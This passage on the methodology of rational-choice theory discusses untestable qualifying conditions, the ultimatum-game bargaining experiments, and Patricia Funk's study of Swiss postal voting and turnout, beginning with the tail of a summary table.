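| An ordering fits people who choose consistently | It can be | No | No |
| The theory of voting doesn't cover turnout | Not by those who first tested it on turnout | Yes | Yes, a single vote hardly affects the result |
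| Bargaining theory holds unless the parties' power is "too asymmetric" | Yes, for later experiments | Only once someone defines "too asymmetric" | Possibly, because people have little incentive to learn |

The last row comes from Samuelson's discussion of the ultimatum game. Binmore, Avner Shaked and John Sutton suggested that power is unusually one-sided in this game and that the theory might predict behaviour better in a two-stage version. Their experiments with a two-stage game produced results much closer to the theory's predictions. Samuelson asks what "too asymmetric" means, because without a numerical threshold a defender of the theory can explain away any failure by calling the game too asymmetric. The same question applies to Binmore's own conditions of simplicity, adequate incentives and opportunities to learn.

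Researchers often discover a theory's limits through its failures. A physicist who had never dropped a feather, for example, might not think of air resistance. A condition suggested by a failure can become legitimate, but that failure can't also count as evidence for it. Researchers have to use the condition to sort new cases, then test the theory on some that meet it and some that don't. If the theory does equally well in both groups, the supposed reason for the original failure is wrong.

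Suppose a researcher says that the theory of voting predicts how costs affect turnout but does not explain why people vote. The theory might predict the effect of costs because people's sense of duty stays much the same when voting becomes more or less convenient. A researcher could then use the theory before the next closure of polling places, identifying the affected voters from a map. The theory would probably fail when a change in cost also changes people's motives for voting.

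Switzerland provided such a case when its cantons introduced postal voting. Voting became much easier, but the economist Patricia Funk found that turnout did not rise much, and that the effect on turnout was least favourable in cantons with many small communities. She argues that people in small communities used to vote partly so that their neighbours would see them at the polling place, and that postal voting gave them an excuse not to appear.
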